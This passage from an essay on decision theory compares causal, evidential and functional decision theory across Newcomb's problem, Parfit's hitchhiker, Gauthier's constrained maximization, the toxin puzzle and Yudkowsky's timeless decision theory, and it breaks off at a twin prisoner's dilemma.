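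where u(o) is the utility of outcome o and the sum runs over all outcomes. No agent can average more than the highest E(a). Choosing at random doesn't help, because it only produces an average of these numbers.

A CDT agent who knows the mechanism counts its entire response to her act, because the mechanism responds only after she acts, which makes the response an effect of the act. CDT holds everything else fixed, and her act doesn't change anything else. The value U(a) she calculates therefore equals E(a), and she picks the act with the highest value. Another agent might beat her in a single game by luck, but no other algorithm does better on average. EDT fails on this class, since Newcomb's Soda is in it.

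The old theory solves action-determined problems. The method's next step is to find a wider class, and the decision-determined problems are that class. It contains every action-determined problem, provided that agents do what they decide to do. If a mechanism responds to your eating vanilla ice cream, we can also describe it as responding to your being someone who decides on vanilla. We can't always translate in the other direction, because Newcomb's predictor responds to your decision a day before you act on it, when there is no completed act for it to respond to.

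### Gloria

On the wider class, the agent to match is Gloria, who has the decision-type with the best expected outcome. The argument that nobody outperforms her follows the one for CDT. Let g(o | d) be the chance that the mechanism gives outcome o to an agent with decision-type d. This chance is the same for every agent of that type, so each type has one expected payoff, Σ g(o | d) × u(o), and Gloria's type has the highest.

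In Newcomb's problem and the soda trial, these payoffs are the ones in the table of commitments, so Gloria takes one box and eats vanilla. In an action-determined problem, g gives the same chances as f, and Gloria makes the same choices as CDT or equally good ones.

Gloria isn't an EDT agent, although the two agree in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent considers the probability of the million given that she finds herself eating chocolate, which is 90%. Gloria considers how the mechanism assigns sodas to people who decide on chocolate. It gives each soda to half of them, as it does with everyone else.

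This result may seem too easy, because Gloria is unbeatable by construction. A causal decision theorist will also say that we have evaluated the wrong thing, because when you stand in front of the boxes, the forecast is in the past and you are choosing an act, not a decision-type. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects to the similar view that you have in effect made your decision before the predictor examines you. He thinks it conflicts with the commonsense idea that people can reconsider and change their minds. A defender of Gloria can agree that people reconsider, because your decision-type is the choice you finally reach, after any change of mind, and an accurate predictor forecasts that same choice.

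### How a CDT agent becomes Gloria

CDT agents have their own reason to care about decision-types, if they think about them early enough. If an agent hears about the boxes on Monday, as in the earlier example, how she binds herself will causally affect Tuesday's forecast. The same is true of any mechanism that assesses her later, because the act of binding herself gives her a certain decision-type from then on.

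So the choice of how to bind herself is an action-determined problem, even though the problem she is preparing for is not. CDT is optimal on action-determined problems, so she evaluates each possible commitment by its true expected payoff. For a commitment to decision-type d, this is Σ g(o | d) × u(o), the same number that Gloria uses. She binds herself to Gloria's choice, and from then on the two behave identically on this problem.

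This answers the first of the four questions, about which algorithm the agent would prefer to her own. If she expects many decision-determined problems but doesn't know which ones, she would rather become Gloria than write a separate commitment for each, because it would be simpler. This holds at least for mechanisms that have not yet examined her.

She would also pay up to $799,000 for a way to bind herself before the predictor examines her. Gloria gets the same payoff without buying anything or needing to hear about the game in advance.

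### Coin-flippers

Newcomb's problem as Nozick first wrote it isn't quite decision-determined. A footnote adds that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if she foresees that you will choose at random, for example by flipping a coin. If you take one box because of a coin flip, you get nothing, while someone who takes one box after thinking it over gets $1,000,000. The payoff depends on how you chose, much as it does with the alphabetical superintelligence.

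Neal considers the restriction unmotivated. The predictor might as well withhold the million from people who use logarithms while they deliberate. He mentions an alternative from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If you would take one box with probability p, the predictor puts the million in with probability p. We can then treat p as your decision-type, and the problem is back in the class. Your expected payoff is

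$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p)

which is highest when p is 1, so Gloria always takes one box. She does the same in Nozick's version, since the penalty never falls on someone who doesn't randomize. The footnote affects what the general argument covers but not what she does.

Gloria's need to know the whole mechanism is more of a limitation. A record of past results isn't enough, because Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Soda can have the same record and she chooses differently in them. Even small details can matter. Neal works out a case in which the predictor simulates you three times, including your randomizing, and goes by the majority. If one simulation takes both boxes and the other two take one, the predictor still predicts one box, and the real you will occasionally collect the extra $1,000. The best plan is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which has an expected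 payoff eight cents higher than always taking one box.

Real agents seldom have descriptions like these. They are uncertain about how the world works and have to infer what depends on their decisions, so Gloria is a target that Yudkowsky's general algorithm is meant to reach.

### A predictor you could build

Neal makes the strongest recent case that CDT needs no repair, starting with the question of how anyone could make these forecasts. He argues that people disagree about Newcomb's problem because they don't explain how the predictor works, and that CDT gives the right answer once they do.

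A predictor with today's technology could sort people into categories and record how often each category takes one box. She could ask whether you were born in North America and whether you have taken a philosophy course, then measure your height and brain volume. Four yes-or-no facts like these produce 16 categories. To learn how people in each category behave, she would have to convince a large sample of them that they were already playing against an accurate predictor, which would be expensive and dishonest but possible.

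The forecasts needn't be very accurate. One of Neal's examples divides people into two categories. The larger contains 80% of people, of whom 5% take one box, and the smaller contains the other 20%, of whom 55% take one box. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in a category, she correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. By randomizing some of her forecasts, she can correctly predict 77% of each. That is far above the 50.05% accuracy at which EDT starts to recommend one-boxing.

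The theories disagree, though, only if the player knows nothing about herself that makes her more or less predictable than everyone else. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy student. The contestant knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no further evidence, so EDT also tells her to take both.

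Neal argues for two-boxing using a simpler *impersonal* problem. The predictor makes one forecast for a whole population. She fills everybody's opaque box if most people would take one box, and nobody's if most would take both. You know the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and you consider these equally likely. If you think you are a typical member of the population, finding yourself taking one box raises your probability that one-boxers are the majority from 50% to 80%, so EDT recommends taking one box.

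But everyone in this population has the same amount in the opaque box, so the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, whatever that amount is. One-boxers often argue against two-boxing on the grounds that two-boxers end up poorer, but that argument doesn't work within this population.

When the predictor uses categories, Neal thinks the same reasoning applies, though there are more groups and the causes are less obvious. He describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in what they eat, which church they attend and whether they have read *Peer Gynt* or *The Divine Comedy*. Any of these differences might be connected to how people choose between the boxes, and the predictor could be using any of them. You can't say which one links your choice to her forecast, but for each link you can think of, you would do better by taking both boxes, so Neal concludes that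 you should take both.

The two classes show how much of this a one-boxer can accept. A predictor who goes by birthplace and height is not responding to your decision-type, since deciding differently would change neither. Committing yourself a week earlier wouldn't move you into another category either, so a CDT agent wouldn't want to bind herself. The category plays the same role as the soda, and an agent who reasons like Gloria takes both boxes. But the predictor's records describe how other people chose, and if some of them reasoned exactly as you do, it is less clear that the forecast is independent of your decision.

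### A predictor who simulates you

A predictor who relies on categories can't be right almost every time, because your choice might depend on a memory that happens to surface, or on whether your pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require a detailed simulation of your thoughts and surroundings. Such a simulation is far beyond present technology and may be impossible.

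Suppose the predictor can simulate you anyway. Neal assumes a *functionalist* view of consciousness, in which a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. The simulation is then conscious and its experience is just like yours, so as you deliberate, you can't tell whether you are the real participant or the simulation.

If you are real, taking one box instead of two costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, your taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With a 50% chance of each, the causal benefit of one-boxing is

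0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

So CDT takes one box. Dominance reasoning no longer works, because you don't know whether the box's contents are already fixed. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff as long as the chance that you are the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

The calculation also assumes that the simulation wants the real participant to be rich. A simulation who cared only about herself would gain nothing from either choice, since the predictor will presumably switch her off. If you would be that selfish as a simulation, you should choose as though you were real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a simulation to be so indifferent to you when she shares nearly all your thoughts and can't rule out being you.

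Neal's CDT agent and Gloria therefore make the same choices against both of these predictors. They differ on a highly accurate predictor that doesn't create a mind you might be. Neal doubts that such a predictor is possible. But if detailed simulations were possible and were not conscious, he says, you would know that you weren't one, and you should treat the forecast like a forecast from categories. On this view, even if two predictors ran the same computation and had the same perfect record, whether you should take one box or two would depend on whether that computation was conscious. Gloria takes one box whether or not it is conscious.

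This is harder to avoid when a program faces the problem, since a predictor could copy the program exactly and run the copy first. Neal grants that this would allow perfect forecasts, but he regards the program's case as a different problem from the human one and isn't sure the two have the same answer.

Causal decision theorists who don't want their advice to depend on consciousness can take both boxes against every predictor. They then have to accept that on Monday they would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for a way to stop themselves from choosing rationally on Wednesday. Many accept this, including Joyce, who holds that two-boxers choose rationally even though one-boxers get the money.

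One-boxers who follow Gloria have to give up $1,000 while knowing that nothing they do now can change what is in the other box. They also can't argue, as many one-boxers do, that people who take one box usually turn out to be rich, because the same is true of people who eat chocolate ice cream in the soda trial.

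## Parfit's hitchhiker: agents whose intentions can be read

People can read each other's intentions to some extent without simulating anyone. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. A stranger, the only other driver there, stops for him. The man can't pay now, so he promises a large reward if the stranger will drive him home. But he is *transparent*, meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. He is also *never self-denying*, which means that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. The stranger can tell, and leaves him in the desert for the night.

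Parfit argues that the man can't simply decide to keep his promise, even though deciding would get him home, because you can't decide to do something if you know that you won't do it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a version with higher stakes, in which the traveller is dying. The driver wants the traveller to withdraw $1,000 for her from a cash machine when they reach the city. She can't enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Staying in the desert would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

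A CDT agent who has reached the city gains nothing by paying, so he doesn't pay. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, although he would take one box in Newcomb's problem, where he hasn't seen inside the opaque box and his choice is therefore evidence about its contents. In the city he already knows he has survived, so learning that he is about to pay would only be bad news. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, whereas functional decision theory recommends paying.

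Many people think the traveller should pay, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this intuition may be partly moral, since a traveller who keeps the money betrays someone who saved his life. We can leave morality out by comparing only what each sort of traveller should expect to get.

### How much the driver has to see

Let V be the value of a rescue, c the fee, and 0 the value of staying in the desert. Suppose the driver reads each sort of traveller correctly with probability p, and gives a ride only to those she believes. A traveller who would pay gets a ride if she reads him correctly, and one who wouldn't pay gets a ride if she makes a mistake. Their expected payoffs are:

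- Payer: p × (V − c)
- Non-payer: (1 − p) × V

The payer does better when p × (V − c) is greater than (1 − p) × V, which we can rearrange as

p > V / (2V − c)

For V = $1,000,000 and c = $1,000, the threshold is about 0.50025, so paying is the better policy even if the driver predicts barely better than a coin flip. The threshold for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem was 0.5005, about twice as far above one half. It was higher because a two-boxer always collects the extra $1,000, while a non-payer saves the fee only if he gets a ride, which happens about half the time when the driver is close to guessing.

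Wapner (2024) puts the accuracy of real lie detection at roughly 70% to 80%. At 75% accuracy, a payer can expect $749,250 and a non-payer $250,000, and paying would be the better policy at any fee below about $667,000. At higher fees, paying is better only if the driver reads intentions more accurately, and the required accuracy approaches 100% as the fee approaches the value of the traveller's life.

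The driver may also be better at reading one sort of traveller than the other. If she believes payers with probability s and non-payers with probability f, paying is better when

s / f > V / (V − c)

which is about 1.001 here. Even if she is so gullible that she gives rides to 90% of non-payers, it pays to be a payer as long as she gives rides to at least 90.1% of payers. Parfit's traveller is perfectly transparent, but one who could hide nearly everything would still face almost the same choice.

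### Parfit: good dispositions and irrational acts

Parfit uses the case to examine the *self-interest theory*, which holds that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his own life go as well as possible. On this theory, it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. The traveller is disposed never to do this, and that disposition makes him worse off. Parfit calls a theory *indirectly self-defeating* for someone if trying to achieve the aims it gives him makes him achieve them less well. Parfit isn't interested in people who fail through incompetence, such as a thief who keeps getting caught, and the traveller makes no such mistakes.

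Parfit doesn't think this refutes the theory, because the theory also applies to acts that change our motives. If the traveller can make himself trustworthy and would be better off that way, it would be irrational for him not to do it. Paying the driver later is still irrational, because it is worse for him. But he pays because of a disposition worth having, and Parfit calls this *rational irrationality*.

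Parfit's novelist Kate is in a similar position. She finds her work rewarding because she cares intensely about her books, but caring this much also drives her to keep working until she collapses, exhausted and depressed. She believes these bouts of overwork are irrational, but she could stop them only by caring less about her books, and then she would be bored and worse off overall.

Another of Parfit's examples draws on the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe, and will probably kill the whole family even if he does. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane. He begs the robber to kill the children because he loves them, and the robber can no longer make him open the safe. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though it makes him act irrationally.

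Parfit accepts only the first of Yudkowsky's four questions. He agrees that the traveller would prefer a trustworthy person's way of choosing and should acquire it if he can, but he sees no reason to change the theory of which *acts* are rational. The theory does well on action-determined problems, including the problem of which dispositions to acquire, and Parfit doesn't claim that it does well on a wider class. His answer can save a traveller who changes his disposition before the driver reads him. A traveller who can't change in time stays in the desert, but Parfit doesn't count that against the theory.

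Some people may be unable to do what they believe is irrational. They could become trustworthy only by changing their beliefs about rationality, perhaps with the help of a hypnotist who also makes them forget the visit. Under the self-interest theory, they should then believe a different theory. Parfit also accepts this, because a theory can be true even if believing it harms us.

### Gauthier: acts inherit the rationality of dispositions

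The philosopher David Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion, most fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that we should choose the dispositions that maximize our expected utility, and that an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. If trustworthiness is the best disposition for the traveller, he acts rationally when he pays.

*Rational Agent, Rational Act* (Darwall 1986) summarizes Gauthier's rule of *constrained maximization* as keeping mutually beneficial agreements in prisoner's dilemmas and maximizing your own utility everywhere else. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate. A *straightforward* maximizer always defects, and other people keep him out of their agreements if they can tell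 what he is like.

Parfit objected that it would be better still to seem trustworthy while remaining self-interested. Gauthier replied that people are too *translucent* to keep this up, because others can see our intentions well enough, though not perfectly, to notice the pretence.

Chapter VI of *Morals by Agreement* asks how much they have to see. Set the payoff for exploiting someone at 1 and the payoff for being exploited at 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player C and mutual defection gives each D, where C is greater than D. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability m, and otherwise both defect. When a straightforward maximizer meets a constrained one, he fools her with probability x, and otherwise both defect. The expected payoffs are:

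- Constrained: r × [m × C + (1 − m) × D] + (1 − r) × (1 − x) × D
- Straightforward: r × [x + (1 − x) × D] + (1 − r) × D

Constraint pays when the first line is greater than the second, which gives Gauthier's condition:

m / x > (1 − D) / (C − D) + (1 − r) × D / [r × (C − D)]

If C is 2/3 and D is 1/3, the right-hand side is 1 + 1/r. When half the population is constrained, recognition must therefore be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If m is 2/3 and x is 1/5 in that population, m/x is 3⅓, and constrained maximizers average 0.411 while straightforward ones average 0.400. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, m/x must be above 11.

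The traveller needed a ratio of only 1.001, because his fee was tiny compared with his life and he didn't have to judge anyone else. Constrained maximizers have to read other people as well as be readable, and misreading someone loses them a lot compared with what they gain by cooperating. So the traveller's low threshold doesn't show that a little readability is generally enough to make keeping agreements worthwhile.

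Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds the possibility that people exploit each other by accident. He also finds a deeper flaw in treating constraint as a strategic choice, because the argument may work only for one rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation above holds r fixed while one person chooses a disposition, but if everyone else is choosing by the same reasoning, r depends on what they conclude.

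The rule is also hard to state for players who can read each other completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that it isn't clear what two players do if each will cooperate when the other would cooperate in return. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote a program that approximates the rule and cooperates with its own copies. But his program for *reciprocal cooperation* does just as well against copies of itself, constrained maximizers and players who always defect, and it does better against players who always cooperate, because it exploits them. So constrained maximization isn't the best algorithm even for this class of opponents.

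Constrained maximization handles the problems that straightforward maximization already handled, plus agreements between people whose intentions can be read. On its own, the rule "keep agreements in prisoner's dilemmas, otherwise maximize" looks like a lookup table with two entries. Gauthier's principle about dispositions gives a reason for the rule, but the principle also applies to any other problem where having a certain disposition benefits the agent, including Newcomb's problem, which involves no agreement.

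### McClennen: keeping to the plan

Edward McClennen starts from plans. Suppose Row moves first and Column moves second, after seeing what Row did. Yudkowsky takes these payoffs from McClennen, with Row's first in each cell:

| | Column plays X | Column plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays B | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column always gains by playing Y. Row can foresee this, so he plays B and each of them gets 2. If Row could count on Column to answer A with X, he would play A, and they would get 4 and 3. Row is in the driver's position and Column is in the traveller's.

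A *resolute* Column compares whole plans before the game, sees that "answer A with X" leads to the best result she can get, and follows that plan when her turn comes. She doesn't need a drug, a hypnotist or a penalty for breaking her word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) attributes to McClennen, and to Gauthier's later work, the view that rationality means following the deliberative procedure that best serves your concerns. That procedure may not be the one that picks the best act at each moment.

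Step-by-step maximization handles any sequence of choices where each step of the best plan still looks best when you reach it. Resolute choice is meant to also cover sequences where a later step looks bad when you reach it, as long as adopting the plan was a good choice. This includes the hitchhiker's case, since he can adopt a plan while the driver is still looking at him.

It also includes temptation. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that delivers electric current at settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back permanently. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so moving up always looks worthwhile, yet if he keeps moving up he will end up in agony. A resolute man plans to stop at a comfortable setting and stops when he reaches it.

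Being resolute helps Column only if Row knows she is resolute, so McClennen's solution also depends on intentions being readable. It requires a plan made in advance, too. If Newcomb's predictor examined you last week and you hear about the boxes only today, you have no such plan, but Gloria still takes one box in this case.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*, from 1983, separates the three views. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you do intend to drink it, the money will reach your account tomorrow morning, and you can keep it whether or not you drink. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for backing out.

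Most people would drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will already either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you can see tonight that you won't drink, you can't intend to.

Parfit's view implies that you should form the intention if you can, but that drinking would still be irrational. Kavka's rules exclude artificial ways of forming it, so an agent who agrees with Parfit and never does what she thinks is irrational gets nothing. Gauthier and McClennen think that if you did well to adopt the plan, you are rationally required to drink. Their agent can intend to drink because she knows that she will, so she gets a million dollars and a day of illness.

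Many people who accept resoluteness against temptation reject it here. Michael Bratman, another defender of planning, separates the cases by asking whether you would later regret dropping the plan. Quinn's self-torturer would regret turning the dial up too far, but you would have nothing to regret if you had the million and didn't drink the toxin. The traveller who keeps his $1,000 has nothing to regret either, so the test doesn't support sticking to the plan to pay, which he needs to get a ride out of the desert.

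Kavka's billionaire reads intentions perfectly. Suppose he instead relies on a lie detector that judges both sincere and insincere statements correctly 75% of the time. If you value avoiding the illness at $1,000, sincerely intending to drink and then drinking is worth $749,000, while falsely saying you intend to drink is worth $250,000.

The best outcome would be to hold the intention at midnight and drop it in the afternoon. The puzzle differs from Newcomb's problem here because the billionaire pays you for intending to drink, not for correctly predicting what you will do. If nobody can hold the intention without later drinking, the problem is decision-determined, and Gloria drinks. If some people can sincerely intend to drink and then change their minds, they do better than Gloria, and the reward depends on more than their final decision.

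### Parfit's objection and Gauthier's replies

Parfit's main argument against Gauthier is about threats. You share a desert island with someone who always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for him too. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he uses it to make you his slave. You can escape by becoming a *threat-ignorer*, someone who never gives in to threats, and letting him see it. He then has no reason to threaten you, so this is a good disposition to acquire. One day he forgets that you ignore threats and says he will blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut, and you know he will do it if you refuse.

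If acts inherit the rationality of the dispositions behind them, it is rational to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, follows his later retreat, which leads through three versions of the principle. They differ on when it is rational to act on a disposition:

| Rational if ... | Traveller, once home | Threat over the coconut |
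|---|---|---|
| you reasonably expected to gain by acquiring it | pay | refuse and die |
| you still have reason to think that acquiring it made your life go better | pay | hand it over, unless the disposition has already done you enough good |
| you have reason to think that having it now makes your life go better | keep the money | hand it over |

Gauthier moved to the second version, which lets you abandon a disposition that has failed. Parfit then changed the story so that being a threat-ignorer had already saved your life once. On balance the disposition has made your life go better, so the second version again implies that you should die for the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

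The third version avoids this, but it no longer supports keeping promises. Being trustworthy helped the traveller while the driver was deciding whether to take him. Once he is home, the disposition only costs him money, unless he is negotiating another agreement at the time.

When they act, the traveller and the islander each have a disposition that it was rational to acquire, and each knows that acting on it now will do him no good. Someone who thinks the traveller should pay because his disposition was a good one has to explain why the islander shouldn't, for the same reason, act on his and die. Gauthier originally answered that both should act on their dispositions, which is at least consistent.

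Gauthier gave another reply to David Lewis in a debate about nuclear deterrence. Lewis thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate against an attack, but irrational to retaliate. Gauthier answered that you can't consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. According to Parfit, the intention or disposition is enough for the policy to succeed, and the acts are unwelcome side effects.

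This distinction is easiest to apply to the robber's victim. While he is insane, he might burn his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier said that such acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit then supposed that the robber had seen the victim take the drug and already knew what it does, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. Because the act still results from a useful disposition, Gauthier's principle implies that it is rational, which is very hard to believe.

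The distinction is less convincing if the driver is a perfect predictor, because she then rescues only people who will pay. The distinction is more convincing if she relies on something that usually accompanies paying, such as a sincere promise.

Parfit also credits Shelly Kagan with an objection to Gauthier's early argument, which began from the self-interest theory and claimed that we would be better off believing Gauthier's theory instead. The objection is that the two theories are incompatible, so if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the self-interest theory is false, the fact that it implies we should believe Gauthier's is no evidence that Gauthier's is true. Gauthier granted that false beliefs about rationality would still be false even if a demon rewarded people for holding them.

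So when someone uses Yudkowsky's first question, a CDT agent's wish to become someone who pays doesn't prove that paying is rational. Yudkowsky's method also depends on the claim that Parfit's hitchhiker, unlike the Alphabetical Box, rewards a decision.

### Blushes and self-deception

That claim is only partly true for a driver who reads faces. The threshold calculation assumed that her chance of believing a traveller depends only on whether he would pay. But whether he blushes or hesitates may also depend on how he reached his decision.

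Imagine two travellers who would both pay. One never considers doing anything else. The other works through the expected payoffs, notices that it would be pleasant to keep the money, and then decides to pay. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the driver believes the first, but only a 70% chance that the driver believes the second, who looks shifty. They have the same decision-type, but the first can expect $949,050 and the second only $699,300.

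The argument that nobody outperforms Gloria relied on each decision-type having a single expected payoff, so it doesn't apply here. She makes the same decision as both travellers, and her payoff depends on which of them she looks like.

A third traveller sincerely believes that he will pay, but finds in the city that he would rather not. If the driver believes him as often as he believes the first traveller, the third can expect $950,000, more than either of the people who pay can expect. This kind of self-deception may be fairly common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people in the toxin puzzle might dwell on a superstitious fear that taking the money without drinking would jinx them. That false belief could let them form the intention to drink, which would win them the million.

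Yudkowsky calls mixed problems like this *decision-contaminated*. Your decision-type affects your outcome, so the problem isn't action-determined, but other things about you affect it too, so it isn't decision-determined either. Unlike the superintelligence in the Alphabetical Box, the driver responds mostly to whether the traveller will pay, and the traveller's way of thinking only shifts the odds.

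You can still compare decisions if you hold the traveller's way of thinking fixed. Suppose the driver believes a calculating traveller 70% of the time if the traveller would pay, and 30% of the time if the traveller knows he wouldn't. Deciding to pay then raises the traveller's expected payoff from $300,000 to $699,300. He might do better still with a more honest face or a talent for fooling himself, but neither is an option in this decision.

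## Timeless and functional decision theory: choosing the output of a computation

An agent without a full description of the mechanism needs another way to match Gloria on decision-determined problems. Yudkowsky's answer to the fourth question in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) is that an agent should choose as though it controls the output of the computation it is running, including wherever else that computation is run or simulated.

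### Two calculators

Imagine two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, each set to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both, but you haven't done the multiplication. Someone you trust tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a 50% chance. The chance that both screens will show 669,186 is also about 50%, because the screens will match.

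A standard causal graph gives the wrong answer, 25%. The only link it shows between the calculators is the factory that made them, and once you know the complete state of each calculator, knowing about the factory adds no information about either screen. By the rules for reading such graphs, the screens are then independent, like two dice. Someone who believed this might make a losing bet that the Mongolian screen will show one number and the Neptunian screen the other.

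Yudkowsky corrects the graph by adding a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents your uncertainty about arithmetic, and it works like a common cause that you can't observe directly. If you see one screen, you learn the value of the node and can predict the other screen. A graph without the node makes bad predictions, but including it doesn't imply that numbers physically affect the calculators.

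A *computation* here is fully specified, so it has one fixed output. For example, 678 × 987 is a computation, while "multiply" is an algorithm whose output depends on its input.

### Putting the decision in the graph

*Timeless decision theory* treats an agent's decision the same way. Suppose Andy's mind runs on a computer, so a predictor can copy it exactly. She copies him at 7 a.m., puts the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. Andy makes his own choice at 8 a.m.

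In the timeless graph, a node for the output of Andy's decision computation has arrows to the copy's choice and to Andy's choice. The copy's choice has an arrow to the opaque box, and the box and Andy's choice each have an arrow to his payoff. No arrow runs from Andy's choice to the box, so nothing has to travel back in time.

The timeless procedure sets the computation's node to each possible output in turn, follows the arrows to find what else changes, and calculates the expected utility. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. The box is full when the node is set to "one box" and empty when it is set to "both boxes", so Andy takes one box.

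A CDT agent changes only the choice at 8 a.m. Yudkowsky objects that this makes the agent treat himself as a special case. Bob, a causal decision theorist, watches a thousand games and learns to predict what is in each player's opaque box from the player's choice. When it is his turn, he switches to a graph in which his own choice tells him nothing about the box. If 63 of the last 100 boxes were full, he may think that his has a 63% chance of being full. He would then take both boxes and pay $100 for a bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full, and he would lose the $100. Bob can avoid this loss by first working out that he will take both boxes, but then he needs to know his decision before he makes it.

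Yudkowsky also suggests an experiment in which Bob takes one box just once, out of curiosity, and finds a million dollars where his graph predicted nothing. A causal decision theorist would instead have some force the predictor didn't foresee press the one-box button for Bob, who would then get nothing, as CDT predicts. Each side is right about its own experiment, because the first changes Bob's decision and the second changes only his act. Neither experiment can show which change an agent should consider when she chooses.

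### The functional rule

Yudkowsky and Soares state functional decision theory (FDT) as an equation that differs from CDT's in what it changes. They use an operator from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. "do(X = a)" means setting the variable X to the value a, recalculating everything downstream of X in the graph, and leaving the rest alone. If V is the agent's utility and x is what she has observed, each theory picks the option a with the highest value of:

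- EDT: E(V | Act = a, Observation = x)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Observation = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E is the expected value under the supposition after the bar. P stands for the agent's beliefs and G for her graph, so FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the computation she is running. The rule refers to itself, but this is harmless because she can have a variable for her output without knowing its value. An EDT or CDT agent updates her beliefs on the observation x, while an FDT agent uses x to identify which output she is choosing.

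The graph has to show everything that *subjunctively depends* on the output. Two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function if they both compute it. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if humans built one, aliens built the other on the far side of the universe, and no common cause explains the match.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, her note depends on the calculation too. But if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither color depends on the other, because a different color in Paris would have made no difference in Tokyo. When an FDT agent imagines a different output, it keeps connections like the scribe's and drops coincidences like the matching colors.

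### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

In the causal graph for Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the output to the agent's act and another runs from the output to the predictor's forecast. The forecast also depends on whether the predictor makes a mistake, and the forecast determines what is in the opaque box. Setting the output to each option in turn gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, so the FDT agent takes one box.

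Even if she is already almost certain that she will take one box, and therefore that the million is probably there, she should not switch to taking both. When she imagines taking both, she imagines her computation returning "both boxes", which would probably have led the predictor to leave the box empty.

The graph for the smoking lesion has no arrow from her output to the lesion or the cancer. The lesion affects her health, and it also determines whether her body runs the computation of someone who likes smoking or of someone who mildly dislikes it. She can't tell which computation she is. Suppose she is in fact the one that likes smoking, and let p be her probability of having the lesion. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 and smoking is worth $1,000. If the other computation wouldn't smoke, her expected payoffs are:

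- Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × $990,000
- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × $990,000

Smoking is better by p × $1,000, so she smokes. The gain is multiplied by p because, without the lesion, the other computation would control what she does.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking lesion problem is badly confused and that philosophers should abandon it. In a population of EDT agents, for example, nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. The statistics must therefore come from people who decide in some other way.

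In Yudkowsky's graph for the chewing-gum case, people without the gene run an evidential computation and avoid gum, while people with the gene run a different computation and chew it. Suppose you have the gene but don't know it. If your computation returned "don't chew", it would return the same for everyone else who runs it. Abstaining would then no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, and all of you would get more abscesses, so the timeless agent chews.

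### The hitchhiker and the twin

For the hitchhiker, the relevant output is what his computation returns when he is in the city. It has one arrow to the driver's judgement of him, which determines whether he gets there, and another to the payment he makes if he does. If the driver is right 99% of the time, setting the output to "pay" gives him an expected payoff of $989,010, while setting it to "don't pay" gives him $10,000. He pays, although he can see that he is already in the city, because when he imagines not paying, he imagines that he would probably still be in the desert.

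This requires a choice about Pearl's operator that doesn't arise in CDT. *Operationalizing FDT*, a recent attempt to fill in the theory's details, distinguishes two versions of the operator, one that keeps your observations of anything downstream of the change and one that discards them. In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of your act is in the future, so you have no such observations to discard. In the hitchhiker's graph, "I am in the city" is downstream of his decision and he has already observed it, so he pays only if the operator discards that observation.

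Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the rule to a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, who reasons exactly as you do but makes her choice in another room. Your payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

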